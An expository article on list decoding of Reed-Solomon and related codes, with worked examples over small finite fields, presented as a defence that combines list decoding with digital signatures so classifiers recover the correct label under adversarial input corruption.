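# List-decodable codes as a defence that recovers the correct label under adversarial corruption

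## What is being protected, and from whom?

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. Ordinary decoding returns one message, while list decoding returns every message whose encoding is close enough to what arrived. This lets the receiver handle more errors, but it may have to choose between several candidates. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) brought list decoding into machine learning in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*. They built a classification task in which every input contains its own label and a digital signature, encoded with a list-decodable code, so a classifier can still output the correct label after an adversary has overwritten part of the input. They wanted to know, as a theoretical question, whether a model can be smaller if the adversaries it must withstand have limited computing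 power.

### An input altered after training

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph. The adversary here alters the input but not the training data or the trained model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their examples include black and white stickers that defeated a road-sign classifier and printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. The mitigations they consider most promising all reduce accuracy or require more computation, and they describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak adversaries until stronger ones broke them. The problem is still open, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) calls it "a major contemporary challenge in machine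 learning".

A record like that is a good reason to want a proof, and a proof needs an exact statement of what the adversary may do. Here the input is a string of symbols, and the adversary has a budget, the largest number of symbols it may change in one input. It can choose any positions within that budget and replace the symbols there with any others. This restriction differs from one that allows only faint noise spread over a whole image. A small budget can be enough to do harm in practice. *XSPA* (2026) describes an attack that disrupted classification, captioning and question answering across six vision-language models by changing only pixels along a fixed X shape.

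The adversary's goal is to make the classifier output something other than the original label. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a cryptographic-style game. A challenger trains a classifier on random examples, draws a fresh input x with its label y, and gives both to the adversary. The adversary may query the classifier and draw more examples. It then returns an altered input x′ and wins if x′ is within the perturbation budget and the classifier gives x′ a label other than y.

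The classifier's output is compared with y, the label of the input before the adversary changed it. An alternative definition would compare it with the correct label for x′ itself. The two definitions agree for photographs, since a few stickers do not turn a stop sign into another sign. They can differ when the label is written inside the input, because an adversary who overwrites the label has arguably made a new input with a new correct answer. Under the definition used here, a classifier that outputs that new answer is still wrong.

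### Codewords and the half-distance limit

*Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory* (Sudan, 2025) shows how one wrong symbol can reverse a message, turning "WE ARE NOT READY" into "WE ARE NOW READY". A crude remedy is to send every letter three times and take a majority vote in each block of three, which corrects any single error within a block. In general, an encoder turns a message of k symbols into a longer codeword of n symbols. The rate R = k/n is the share of the codeword that carries information, which is 1/3 for threefold repetition.

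Repetition quickly becomes inefficient as the number of errors grows. Yehuda Lindell explains in his *coding theory lecture notes* (2023) that writing out the whole message 2r + 1 times corrects r errors wherever they fall. The errors spoil at most r copies, so the intact copies form a majority. Protection against 50 errors takes 101 copies, which gives a rate of just under 1 per cent.

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. The minimum distance of a code, written d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. An adversary must therefore change at least d symbols to turn one codeword into another.

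The most important code for this defence is the Reed-Solomon code. It treats the k message symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, and the codeword consists of that polynomial's values at n points. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which is a finite number system in which division works. Two different polynomials of this kind agree only where their difference is zero, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k − 1 has at most k − 1 zeros. Two different codewords therefore agree in at most k − 1 positions and differ in at least n − k + 1. No code with the same n, k and alphabet has a larger minimum distance.

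How many errors can a receiver undo? Suppose that two different codewords c and c′ both lie within t positions of the received string y. The triangle inequality for Hamming distance gives

d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ 2t.

Any two codewords differ in at least d positions, so if fewer than d/2 errors occur, the transmitted codeword is the only one that differs from the received string in fewer than d/2 positions. Recovering it is called unique decoding. For a Reed-Solomon code, unique decoding corrects up to (n − k)/2 errors, a fraction (1 − R)/2 of the codeword, which is less than half for every rate R.

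The guarantee fails once the adversary can corrupt d/2 positions. Suppose each message is two numbers modulo 11 that define a straight line, and its codeword lists the line's values at the points 1 to 7. Two different lines meet at most once, so the minimum distance is 6 and the receiver can always correct two errors. The constant line with value 1 gives the codeword 1111111, and the line f(x) = x gives 1234567. If the receiver gets 1111567, it differs from each codeword in three positions. An adversary who can change three positions could have produced it from either one, so the receiver cannot tell which was sent.

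A better algorithm would not help, because the information is missing. A list decoder would return both messages in this case, and choosing between them requires something other than distance.

### Signatures

What the receiver needs is a mark on the right message that the adversary cannot put on a wrong one. Digital signatures supply it. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- **Generate keys.** Given a security parameter λ, a number that sets how hard forgery should be, this algorithm produces a secret signing key and a public verification key.
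- **Sign.** From the signing key and a message m it computes a signature σ.
- **Verify.** From the verification key, a message and a signature it computes one bit, 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

Verification must accept every signature that the signing algorithm makes. Signatures must also be unforgeable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm given the verification key, one message m and a signature on m has only a negligible chance of producing a different message m′ with a signature that passes verification. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A chance is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in λ.

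This is a weak form of the requirement. The adversary sees only one signed message and cannot choose it, whereas in the 2019 paper the adversary can choose the message after seeing the verification key. The weak form is enough for the 2022 task because every input there comes with a fresh pair of keys and a single signed label. Finding a second signature on the same message does not matter either, since the label would be the same.

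Unforgeability holds only against an adversary with limited computing time. Anyone can run the verification algorithm, so an adversary with unlimited time can try every possible string as a signature on m′ until one passes. A larger λ only makes this search longer. The guarantee also depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, because signature schemes exist if and only if such functions do. Cryptographers treat the existence of one-way functions as a minimal assumption, but nobody has proved it.

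### Two adversaries, two kinds of risk

A bounded adversary must run in polynomial time. An unbounded adversary has unlimited computation and the same budget of changed symbols. Write h(x) for the correct label of x, f for the trained model and b for the budget. The risk of f is then one of two probabilities over a randomly drawn input x:

- **Against an unbounded adversary,** the probability that some x′ within Hamming distance b of x has f(x′) ≠ h(x).
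- **Against a particular bounded adversary A,** the probability that A, given x, h(x) and f, outputs an x′ within distance b of x with f(x′) ≠ h(x).

A learner is robust against bounded adversaries if the second probability, averaged over training samples, is small for every polynomial-time A. (The formula printed for this case in the 2022 paper swaps f and h; the proof uses the version above.) The first probability is the chance that a harmful alteration exists, and the second is the chance that A finds one. Neither relies on keeping the model secret, since the bounded adversary receives f itself. In the signed tasks, it lacks only the signing key.

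Whether the two risks differ by much depends on the problem. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2019 that they do not for one broad family of problems. If the symbols of an input are statistically independent and the budget counts changed symbols, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples with comparatively few changes. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) discuss that result alongside 2019 work by Garg and colleagues, who used signatures to construct tasks where the gap is wide. Garg and colleagues also proved, conversely, that if inputs are easy to sample and distances easy to check, a noticeable gap between the two risks implies that some problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, are hard even on average. So a defence that works only against computationally bounded adversaries needs some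 assumption about computational hardness.

### The correct label, or only an alarm

A classifier under attack can succeed in a weaker sense by detecting a problem and declining to answer. In the first construction in the 2019 paper, the data source attaches a signature to the input, and the classifier outputs a special symbol instead of a label whenever verification fails. An adversary then wins only by causing a wrong label while still passing verification. But an adversary can easily leave the user with no answer, since damaging the signature will usually make verification fail. Garg and colleagues point to a real-time traffic-sign classifier as a system that has to output a label even when the input looks suspicious.

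Researchers are still working on detection. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably rejects every adversarial example within its budget, though it also raises some false alarms on clean inputs. Gluch and colleagues count a defence as successful if it answers mostly correctly or flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

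Detecting altered inputs and labelling them correctly are closely related goals if computing time is unlimited. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector for alterations up to distance ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right label for alterations up to ε/2. The proof again uses the triangle inequality. Given an altered input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a point the detector accepts, and outputs that point's label. The original input is one such point, provided the detector raises no false alarm on it. Any other such point lies within ε of the original, where the detector rejects every input that would get a wrong label. The search is in general far too slow to be a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses the result to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors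 he revisited, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known.

An efficient classifier that must always answer therefore needs more than detection. The 2019 paper's second construction handles this case by setting the label to 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 if it does not. The source repeats the signature so many times that the adversary cannot destroy every copy within its budget, and a computationally bounded adversary cannot forge a signature for an input that lacks one. The risk is negligible against a bounded adversary and at least 1/2 against an unbounded one. The 2022 construction also always answers, but it signs the label itself and uses a list-decodable code instead of repetition.

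The 2022 scheme protects a label only if the data source signs it and encodes the label and signature together before the adversary touches the input. The adversary then overwrites symbols up to its budget. A list decoder returns every label and signature whose codeword lies within that budget of the received input, so the original pair is always on the list. The classifier checks each pair against the verification key, which is included in the same input under its own error-correcting code, and outputs a label that passes. A computationally bounded adversary has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong label through this check, but an unbounded one can forge the signature it needs.

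## How does list decoding return every message near a corrupted codeword?

The list that a decoder returns for a given distance, the list-decoding radius, is useful only if it is short for every string the adversary might deliver. The formal definition therefore puts a condition on the code. A code of length n is (p, L)-list-decodable if, for every string w of n symbols, at most L codewords differ from w in pn positions or fewer, where p is the fraction of symbols the adversary may change. Kumar and Ron-Zewi (2026) state the definition in this form in *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes*. When L = 1, the definition reduces to unique decoding.

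Without a limit on L, the task would be trivial, since a decoder could return every possible message and always include the correct one. Sudan therefore lets L grow no faster than a polynomial in n. A limit is also needed for speed, because a decoder takes at least L steps to write down L messages.

### The original message is always on the list

Suppose the data source encodes a message as the codeword c, and the adversary changes at most pn of its symbols and delivers the result, w. The decoder returns every codeword that differs from w in at most pn positions, so its list includes c.

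This proof holds however the adversary chose the positions and the new symbols, even if it knew the message, the code and the decoding algorithm and had unlimited computing time. Under Sudan's definition, a list decoder must list the original message for every message and every channel function that changes at most a fraction p of the symbols. The defence of Garg and colleagues therefore needs no cryptographic assumption to get the original label and signature onto the list.

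The guarantee holds only up to the radius. If the adversary changes one symbol more than the radius allows, the original codeword is too far from w and the decoder leaves it off the list.

List decoding dates from the 1950s. In *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*, Elias (1957) proposed that a receiver list L messages instead of one, and counted a transmission as successful if the sent message was on the list. He credits J. M. Wozencraft with independently discovering one of the paper's two theorems during his doctoral research. Elias gives an example with four messages, three-bit codewords and lists of three. The source sends 011, the channel flips the middle bit, and the receiver gets 001 and lists messages 1, 2 and 3, which include the right one. A list of three out of four hardly narrows the choice, so the rate is low. For M messages and codewords of length n, Elias defines the rate as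 (log M − log L)/n, which is about 0.14 bits per symbol in this example.

Elias was studying random noise, where the channel flips each bit independently with a fixed probability, so his receiver could still fail on an unlucky block. He found that lists made such failures easier to analyse. List decoding fails when a block receives too much noise, while ordinary decoding also fails at unavoidable weak spots in the code, which are strings about midway between two codewords. An adversary would aim for these strings. Guruswami (2006), in *Algorithmic Results in List Decoding*, finds it interesting that an idea from the study of random noise turned out to be the right one for worst-case errors.

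According to *List Decoding of Folded Reed-Solomon Codes*, there was essentially no progress on efficient list-decoding algorithms for nearly forty years. Guruswami traces the revival to Goldreich and Levin's algorithm for Hadamard codes and to Sudan's algorithm for Reed-Solomon codes in the mid-1990s. Both grew at least partly out of questions in computational complexity theory.

### A codeword as points on a curve

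Write the Reed-Solomon polynomial for a message m₀, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁ as

m(x) = m₀ + m₁x + … + mₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

The encoder evaluates the polynomial at n different points, so the field needs at least n elements. In general, every value depends on all the coefficients, so no single position of the codeword holds the label.

A small code shows how decoding works. It uses the field of 7 elements, the numbers 0 to 6 with arithmetic modulo 7, and k = 2. Each message (m₀, m₁) defines a line y = m₀ + m₁x, and its codeword lists the line's values at x = 1 to 6. The message (0, 1) is the line y = x, which the source sends as 1,2,3,4,5,6. The adversary overwrites the last three symbols and delivers 1,2,3,5,6,0.

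| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, y = x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Received | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Another codeword, y = x + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The minimum distance of this code is n − k + 1 = 5, so unique decoding can correct up to two errors, but the received string has three. It differs in three positions from both the original codeword and the codeword of (1, 1).

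With three changes, the adversary can make a wrong codeword the nearest one. The line y = 2x + 6 has the codeword 1,3,5,0,2,4, which shares only its first symbol with the original. Suppose the adversary delivers 1,2,3,0,2,4, which is three changes from the original but only two from the wrong codeword. A unique decoder, which returns only the nearest codeword's message, would return the wrong message without signalling an error. A list decoder with radius 3 would return both messages.

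The decoder treats the received symbols as points in a plane. The string 1,2,3,5,6,0 gives the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,5), (5,6) and (6,0), and the decoder must find every line that passes through at least three of them. For a general Reed-Solomon code, it must find every polynomial of degree at most k − 1 that passes through at least t of the n points, where n − t is the number of errors it should tolerate.

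A computer could try all 49 possible lines, but the number of messages grows exponentially with k. Guruswami and Sudan (1999) point out in *Improved Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Algebraic-Geometry Codes* that searching all the strings near the received one is no better. Both searches take time exponential in n when the rate and the fraction of errors are fixed.

### Sudan's algorithm

The method in *Decoding Reed Solomon Codes beyond the Error-Correction Diameter* (Sudan, 1997) first finds one curve through every received point, including the corrupted ones, without searching for the errors. It then breaks this curve into simpler pieces, which include the message polynomials.

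The curve is the set of points where some nonzero polynomial in two variables, Q(x, y), equals zero. Q is a sum of terms qᵢⱼxⁱyʲ with unknown coefficients qᵢⱼ. For a received point (a, b), the requirement Q(a, b) = 0 is a linear equation in these unknowns, since a and b are known numbers. The n received points give n equations, all with zero on the right-hand side. Such a system has a solution other than all zeros if it has more unknowns than equations. So as long as Q may have more than n coefficients, a suitable Q exists whatever the adversary did.

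Now substitute a message polynomial m(x) for y. The result,

g(x) = Q(x, m(x)),

is a polynomial in x alone. Wherever m(x) agrees with the received string, the point (a, m(a)) is one of the received points, so g(a) = 0. Every agreement is therefore a zero of g. A nonzero polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so if the number of agreements exceeds the degree of g, then g is zero everywhere.

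This argument works only if g has a low degree. Since m(x) has degree at most k − 1, the substitution turns xⁱyʲ into a polynomial of degree at most i + (k − 1)j, called the term's weighted degree. If the decoder uses only terms of weighted degree at most D, then g has degree at most D, and every message that agrees with the received string in more than D places satisfies Q(x, m(x)) = 0.

The decoder must still extract these messages from Q. If Q is treated as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x, then each message m(x) is a root, so y − m(x) is a factor. Kumar and Ron-Zewi show this directly. For each power j ≥ 1, yʲ − m(x)ʲ is divisible by y − m(x), so Q(x, y) − Q(x, m(x)) is too, and Q(x, m(x)) is zero. The decoder factors Q in polynomial time and picks out every factor of the form y − m(x). It then checks each candidate message against the received string, because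 some candidates can agree with it in too few places.

Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2013), in *Efficient Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes*, illustrate this with a code that sends lines as 14 symbols. Unique decoding corrects six errors in this code, and they look for every line that survives nine, which means every line through at least five of the 14 received points. For lines, weighted degree is the ordinary total degree i + j. There are 15 terms of total degree at most 4, one more than the number of points, so a suitable Q always exists with D = 4. In their picture it factors into

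(y + x)(y − x)(y²/16 + x²/49 − 1).

The two linear factors give the candidates y = −x and y = x. The third factor is an ellipse that passes through the remaining points, and the decoder discards it because it does not have the form y − m(x).

### How much agreement the method needs

A larger D allows more coefficients in Q, and the decoder needs more than n of them, but a smaller D lets it find messages with fewer agreements. The number of terms with weighted degree at most D is more than D²/(2(k − 1)), so a D of about √(2n(k − 1)) gives enough coefficients. The algorithm therefore finds every message that agrees with the received string in more than √(2n(k − 1)) places. For small codes, counting the terms exactly can show that slightly fewer agreements are enough, as it does for the 14 points.

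The weighted degree accounts for part of this performance. Guruswami and colleagues first describe a simpler version that limits the powers of x and y separately and needs more than 2√(n(k − 1)) agreements. This version allows terms in which both powers are high, and these terms have the highest degree after the substitution. Excluding them and using the freed degree for other terms reduces the required agreement by a factor of √2.

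The factoring step also limits the length of the list. Each candidate corresponds to a different factor of Q that is linear in y, and Q has degree at most D/(k − 1) in y. So the list has at most about √(2n/(k − 1)) entries. If n is a hundred times k − 1, the list has at most 14 entries.

The Berlekamp–Welch algorithm from the 1980s follows the same pattern for unique decoding, using a Q of the form A(x) + B(x)y. To see why such a Q exists, suppose the adversary changed a few symbols, and let E(x) be the polynomial that is zero exactly at the changed positions. Then E(x)m(x) − E(x)y is zero at every received point, because y equals m(x) at the unchanged positions and E(x) is zero at the changed ones.

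Kumar and Ron-Zewi also count the coefficients. If n − k is even and A and B have degrees at most (n + k)/2 − 1 and (n − k)/2, there are n + 1 coefficients for n equations. For the six-symbol code, that is seven coefficients for six equations, enough to correct two errors. But because y appears only to the first power, Q can have only one factor of the form y − m(x), so the decoder can return only one message. Sudan's algorithm allows higher powers of y, so Q can have a factor for each of several messages.

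### Three errors in six symbols

In the seven-element example, the original message agrees with 1,2,3,5,6,0 in three places. The decoder must therefore use terms of total degree at most 2, which are 1, x, y, x², xy and y². That gives six coefficients for six equations, and counting would need at least seven to guarantee a nonzero solution. In this case a solution exists anyway, because the six points happen to lie on two lines:

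Q(x, y) = (y − x)(y − x − 1) = y² + 5xy + x² + 6y + x, modulo 7.

The factor y − x is zero at the first three points, and the factor y − x − 1 is zero at the last three. At (6,0), for instance, the second factor is 0 − 6 − 1 = −7, which is 0 modulo 7. Factoring Q gives exactly two candidates, y = x and y = x + 1, which correspond to the messages (0, 1) and (1, 1).

No other message belongs on the list, because any third line meets each of these two lines at most once and so passes through at most two of the six points. Each candidate agrees with the received string in three places, so the receiver needs the signatures to choose between them.

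The adversary can also choose false points that do not all lie on one line, for example by delivering 1,2,3,6,6,1. The original message still agrees in three places, but no nonzero Q of total degree 2 passes through all six points. If there were one, Q(x, x) would have degree at most 2 and three zeros, so y − x would be a factor of Q. The other factor would have degree at most 1 and would have to pass through (4,6), (5,6) and (6,1), which do not lie on a line.

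Raising the degree to 3 does not help. Q then has ten coefficients, so a suitable Q must exist, but the argument now requires more than three agreements and the original has only three. Sudan's algorithm alone therefore cannot guarantee recovery from three errors in this code.

### Passing through each point more than once

Guruswami and Sudan closed this gap by requiring Q to have a zero of multiplicity r at each received point, rather than just a zero. For r = 2, the curve Q = 0 usually crosses itself at the point, as two lines do where they meet.

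Q has a zero of multiplicity at least r at (a, b) if the shifted polynomial Q(x + a, y + b), which moves that point to the origin, contains no term xⁱyʲ with i + j less than r. Guruswami and Sudan chose this definition over the usual one with partial derivatives because, in some finite fields, the derivative of a non-constant polynomial can be zero. Modulo 2, for example, the derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero.

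The stronger requirement means that, at each point, all r(r + 1)/2 terms with i + j less than r must have coefficient zero. These equations are still linear in the coefficients of Q, but the decoder must now satisfy nr(r + 1)/2 of them instead of n.

Each agreement now counts r times. Suppose m(x) passes through the received point (a, b). After the shift, its graph passes through the origin, so m(x + a) − b is a multiple of x. Substituting this for y turns each remaining term xⁱyʲ into a multiple of xⁱ⁺ʲ, where i + j is at least r. In the original coordinates, g(x) = Q(x, m(x)) is therefore divisible by (x − a)ʳ. With t agreements, g has at least rt zeros, counted with multiplicity, so it must be zero everywhere once rt exceeds D.

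Raising r from 1 to 2 triples the number of equations, which forces a larger D. But the number of available terms grows roughly with the square of D, so D has to increase only by a factor of about √3. Each agreement gives twice as many zeros, so the required agreement falls to about √3/2, or 87 per cent, of what it was.

For a general r, the same count shows that the decoder finds every message whose number of agreements t satisfies

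t > √(n(k − 1)(1 + 1/r)).

Setting r = 1 gives Sudan's threshold of √(2n(k − 1)) again. As r grows, the threshold approaches √(n(k − 1)), and some finite r is enough for any t above that limit. Guruswami and Sudan write the limit as √(kn) because they use k for the degree of the polynomial, not the number of message symbols.

Multiplicity 2 is enough for the six-symbol code. Six points with three conditions each give 18 equations, and a polynomial of total degree at most 5 has 21 coefficients, so a nonzero Q always exists. If the adversary changes any three or fewer symbols, the original message still agrees in at least three places. The polynomial g then has at least six zeros, counted with multiplicity, but degree at most 5, so it is identically zero and y − m(x) is a factor of Q.

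For the string 1,2,3,6,6,1, which defeated the simpler method, one suitable polynomial is

Q(x, y) = (y − x)²(y − 6)(y − 2x − 3)(y − x − 2), modulo 7.

The squared factor gives multiplicity 2 at the first three points. The other factors are the three lines that join the last three points in pairs, so two of them cross at each of those points. Factoring produces four candidates. The lines y = 6, y = 2x + 3 and y = x + 2 each agree with the received string in only two places, so the final comparison removes them. This leaves only y = x, so the decoder returns the single message (0, 1), even though three errors are too many for unique decoding to correct.

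The equations have other solutions, so the linear algebra may produce a different Q with different spurious factors. The result is the same because the argument about zeros applies to every solution, so each contains the factor y − x. For the earlier string 1,2,3,5,6,0, the square of the old Q is also a solution, and the decoder again returns (0, 1) and (1, 1).

Guruswami notes that list decoding often returns a single answer even beyond the unique-decoding limit. Strings that lie between two codewords are unusual, and for most error patterns a suitable code has only one codeword within the radius. But an adversary that knows the code can deliberately pick one of the unusual strings, so the defence is not guaranteed a single answer.

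### What the decoder has to compute

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but a high multiplicity r makes the linear system large. Kumar and Ron-Zewi set r = 2kn in their proof so that the algorithm reaches the limit for every code. For the six-symbol code, that would give a multiplicity of 24 and 1,800 equations, although 18 equations are enough. An implementer can choose the smallest r that covers the adversary's budget.

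Some of the fast methods for factoring Q make random choices. If the decoder could fail by chance, the guarantee that the original message is always on the list would be slightly weaker. Guruswami and Sudan explain that Q can be factored without randomness in time polynomial in the size of the field, while randomised methods need time polynomial only in the logarithm of that size. A Reed-Solomon code can use a field not much larger than the codeword length n, so the deterministic method still runs in time polynomial in n.

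The algorithm can also use information about which symbols are reliable. If the receiver knows that some symbols are missing, it can drop those points and decode with a smaller n. If it trusts some symbols more than others, it can require a higher multiplicity at the trusted points, so that agreement there counts for more. Guruswami and Sudan describe both extensions. A receiver facing an adversary that may overwrite any symbols within its budget generally has no such information, so the natural choice is to treat every point alike.

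## How much corruption can a list decoder handle?

The limit depends on the code's rate R, since a code with more redundancy can tolerate more errors. For a Reed-Solomon code, unique decoding handles a fraction (1 − R)/2 of wrong symbols. The Guruswami–Sudan algorithm handles about 1 − √R, since its threshold of √(n(k − 1)) agreements is about √R of the codeword. The fraction 1 − √R is called the Johnson radius, after a 1962 theorem by Selmer Johnson. The capacity is 1 − R, and beyond this fraction of errors the lists become exponentially long for every code.

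| Rate R | Unique decoding, (1 − R)/2 | Johnson radius, 1 − √R | Capacity, 1 − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 37.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 1/9 | 44.4% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Because 1 − R = (1 − √R)(1 + √R), capacity is always 1 + √R times the Johnson radius. At low rates the two are nearly equal, and both are about twice the unique-decoding limit. At high rates the Johnson radius is only slightly above the unique-decoding limit. For a code of rate 0.81, the unique-decoding limit is 9.5 per cent, the Johnson radius is 10 per cent and capacity is 19 per cent.

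### Why lists stay short up to the Johnson radius

If too many codewords each agreed with the received string in many places, two of them would agree with each other in more than k − 1 positions, which a Reed-Solomon code does not allow.

Suppose L codewords each agree with the received string in at least A positions, and mark A of those positions for each codeword. This puts LA marks on n positions. Two codewords with a mark at the same position have the same symbol there, so all the pairs together can coincide at most (k − 1)L(L − 1)/2 times. The marks produce the fewest coincidences when they are spread evenly, with LA/n at each position, and even then there are LA(LA/n − 1)/2 of them. Comparing the two counts gives

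L ≤ n(A − k + 1) / (A² − n(k − 1)),

provided that A is greater than √(n(k − 1)).

For the six-symbol code modulo 7, with three agreements required, the bound on the list size is 6 × 2/3 = 4. The string 0,0,2,0,4,1 reaches this bound because the lines y = 0, y = x + 6, y = 2x + 3 and y = 4x + 5 each pass through three of its six points.

For a long code of rate 1/4, the bound allows at most 3 codewords when 40 per cent of the symbols are wrong, 25 when 49 per cent are wrong, and n/4 + 1 when exactly half are wrong. The last case matters because Garg and colleagues set the adversary's budget at exactly (1 − √R)n, which is half the symbols at this rate. For any rate, the list at that distance has at most √(kn) − k + 1 codewords, which is fewer than n.

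Kumar and Ron-Zewi explain that a version of the argument holds for every code because it uses only the distance between codewords. Past the Johnson radius, the bound no longer applies because its denominator is no longer positive. Whether lists stay short there depends on the code.

### Why no code can go past capacity

Determining a polynomial with k coefficients takes k values. Suppose the adversary leaves only k − m symbols unchanged. Over a field of q elements, qᵐ different message polynomials pass through those k − m points, and the decoder has to list them all. If the adversary exceeds capacity by a fraction ε of the codeword's n symbols, m = εn and the list length is exponential in n.

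In any code with qᵏ codewords of length n over an alphabet of q symbols, the average string has at least qᵐ codewords within distance n − k + m. For each codeword, qⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺ᵐ strings share its first k − m symbols, so they differ from it in at most n − k + m positions. Adding these up over all codewords gives qⁿ⁺ᵐ pairs of a codeword and a nearby string. There are only qⁿ strings, so the average string is in qᵐ of these pairs.

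Getting close to capacity also requires longer lists. Kumar and Ron-Zewi give the generalised Singleton bound, under which a code of rate R with lists of at most L entries can handle at most a fraction L/(L + 1) × (1 − R) of errors. The limit is half of capacity with one entry, two-thirds with two, and 90 per cent with nine.

### Folded Reed-Solomon codes

In 2008, Venkatesan Guruswami and Atri Rudra published the first explicit code that reaches capacity with an efficient decoder. Their folded Reed-Solomon code takes an ordinary Reed-Solomon code, evaluated at successive powers 1, g, g², … of a field element g, and groups each run of s consecutive values into one larger symbol. This grouping leaves the rate unchanged.

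Folding restricts how the adversary can spread its changes. Someone who alters every third symbol of an ordinary codeword has changed a third of it, but after folding in threes the same alterations corrupt every symbol. Each surviving symbol also gives the decoder more information, because it contains the related values m(x), m(gx), …, m(gˢ⁻¹x). The decoder can therefore interpolate a polynomial in more than two variables, and it needs fewer correct symbols. A large enough s brings the decoder within any fixed gap of capacity, though the alphabet size grows to a power of n whose exponent increases as the gap shrinks. According to Kumar and Ron-Zewi, newer decoders for codes of this kind run in near-linear time.

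Folding improves the defence only if the corruption budget counts folded symbols. An adversary that can change single values anywhere could corrupt every folded symbol by altering one value in each. A folded code is no stronger against such scattered changes than the Reed-Solomon code it came from.

### Ordinary Reed-Solomon codes reach capacity

Researchers already knew that some ordinary Reed-Solomon codes have short lists beyond the Johnson radius. Alrabiah, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Random Reed–Solomon Codes Achieve List-Decoding Capacity With Linear-Sized Alphabets*, showed that choosing the evaluation points at random is enough to get such a code, over a field whose size is proportional to the code length n. But nobody had an efficient algorithm to find those lists.

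In 2026, a participant in the Ethereum Foundation's Proximity Prize, a public competition, bounded the list size for a code of length 262,144 and rate 1/2 up to 76,790 errors, about ten more than the Johnson radius. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed that idea, submitted under the username nasqret, into a general algorithm with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The algorithm decodes every Reed-Solomon code over a sufficiently large prime field, whatever its evaluation points, up to any fixed gap below capacity.

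The algorithm keeps Sudan's two steps of finding Q and extracting the messages from it. The new ingredient is the derivatives of the message polynomial, which the decoder never receives. Suppose m(x) passes through the received point (a, b). Guruswami and Sudan use only the fact that m(a + h) equals b plus a multiple of h. Taylor's formula, expanded backwards from a + h to a, says more:

m(a + h) = b + h·m′(a + h) + E, where E is divisible by h².

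Because m′ is unknown, the decoder adds a third variable z to Q to represent it. It then expands Q(a + h, b + hz + E, z) and requires the coefficient of hⁱEʲ to be zero whenever i + 2j is less than the multiplicity r. The remaining terms are divisible by hʳ, so Q(x, m(x), m′(x)) has a zero of multiplicity r at a. The corresponding condition in the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm is i + j < r, which holds for about twice as many pairs (i, j).

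The extra variable also adds conditions, but at low rates the decoder still needs fewer agreements. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) show that the required agreement in this case falls from about √(nk) towards √(nk/2). By their formula, at a rate of 1/1000 it drops from 3.2 to about 2.9 per cent of the codeword. With d derivatives, the number of pairs falls by a factor of d + 1. A careful choice of the terms in Q keeps the additional conditions from offsetting this reduction, and with enough derivatives the decoder needs only k(1 + ε) agreements, for any fixed ε above zero.

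The decoder must then find every m(x) that satisfies the differential equation Q(x, m, m′, …) = 0. It uses an algorithm Swastik Kopparty devised for a related family of codes, and this step limits the choice of field. A field of pʳ elements, with p prime, has characteristic p, meaning that adding 1 to itself p times gives 0. In characteristic 2, every polynomial in x² has derivative zero, so even the equation m′ = 0 has exponentially many solutions. If p is larger than k, only constants solve it.

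The first version of the result, *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity in the Low-Rate Regime*, appeared on 4 September 2026 and covered only low rates. Omar Alrabiah, Rohan Goyal and Venkatesan Guruswami then found a simple way to extend it to all constant rates. The decoder adds evaluation points and fills in the missing symbols with zeros, which lowers the rate without removing any agreements. Near capacity, the decoder needs only slightly more than k agreements regardless of codeword length, so it can still find the original message.

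One day after the first version, Jeronimo's *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2026) relaxed the field requirement to any prime q ≥ n and bounded the list size by a polynomial in n alone. The October account by Harsha and colleagues also covers fields of pʳ elements when p > k.

These algorithms take polynomial time for a fixed rate and a fixed gap to capacity, but the exponents are enormous. For a code of rate 1/3 with half its symbols corrupted, the parameters in Harsha and colleagues' proof require about 50 trillion derivatives. The running time is q raised to a multiple of that number, so nobody could run the decoder with these settings.

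### Codes that cannot go further

The condition on the characteristic reflects a real limitation of the codes. Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026), in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes*, show that just past the Johnson radius, some codes over fields of small characteristic have lists longer than any polynomial in the code length n. The list size is n raised to a power that grows with log n. These codes use every field element as an evaluation point, and they cover the rates 1/q² and (1 − 1/q)² over fields of q⁴ᵗ elements, for any prime power q.

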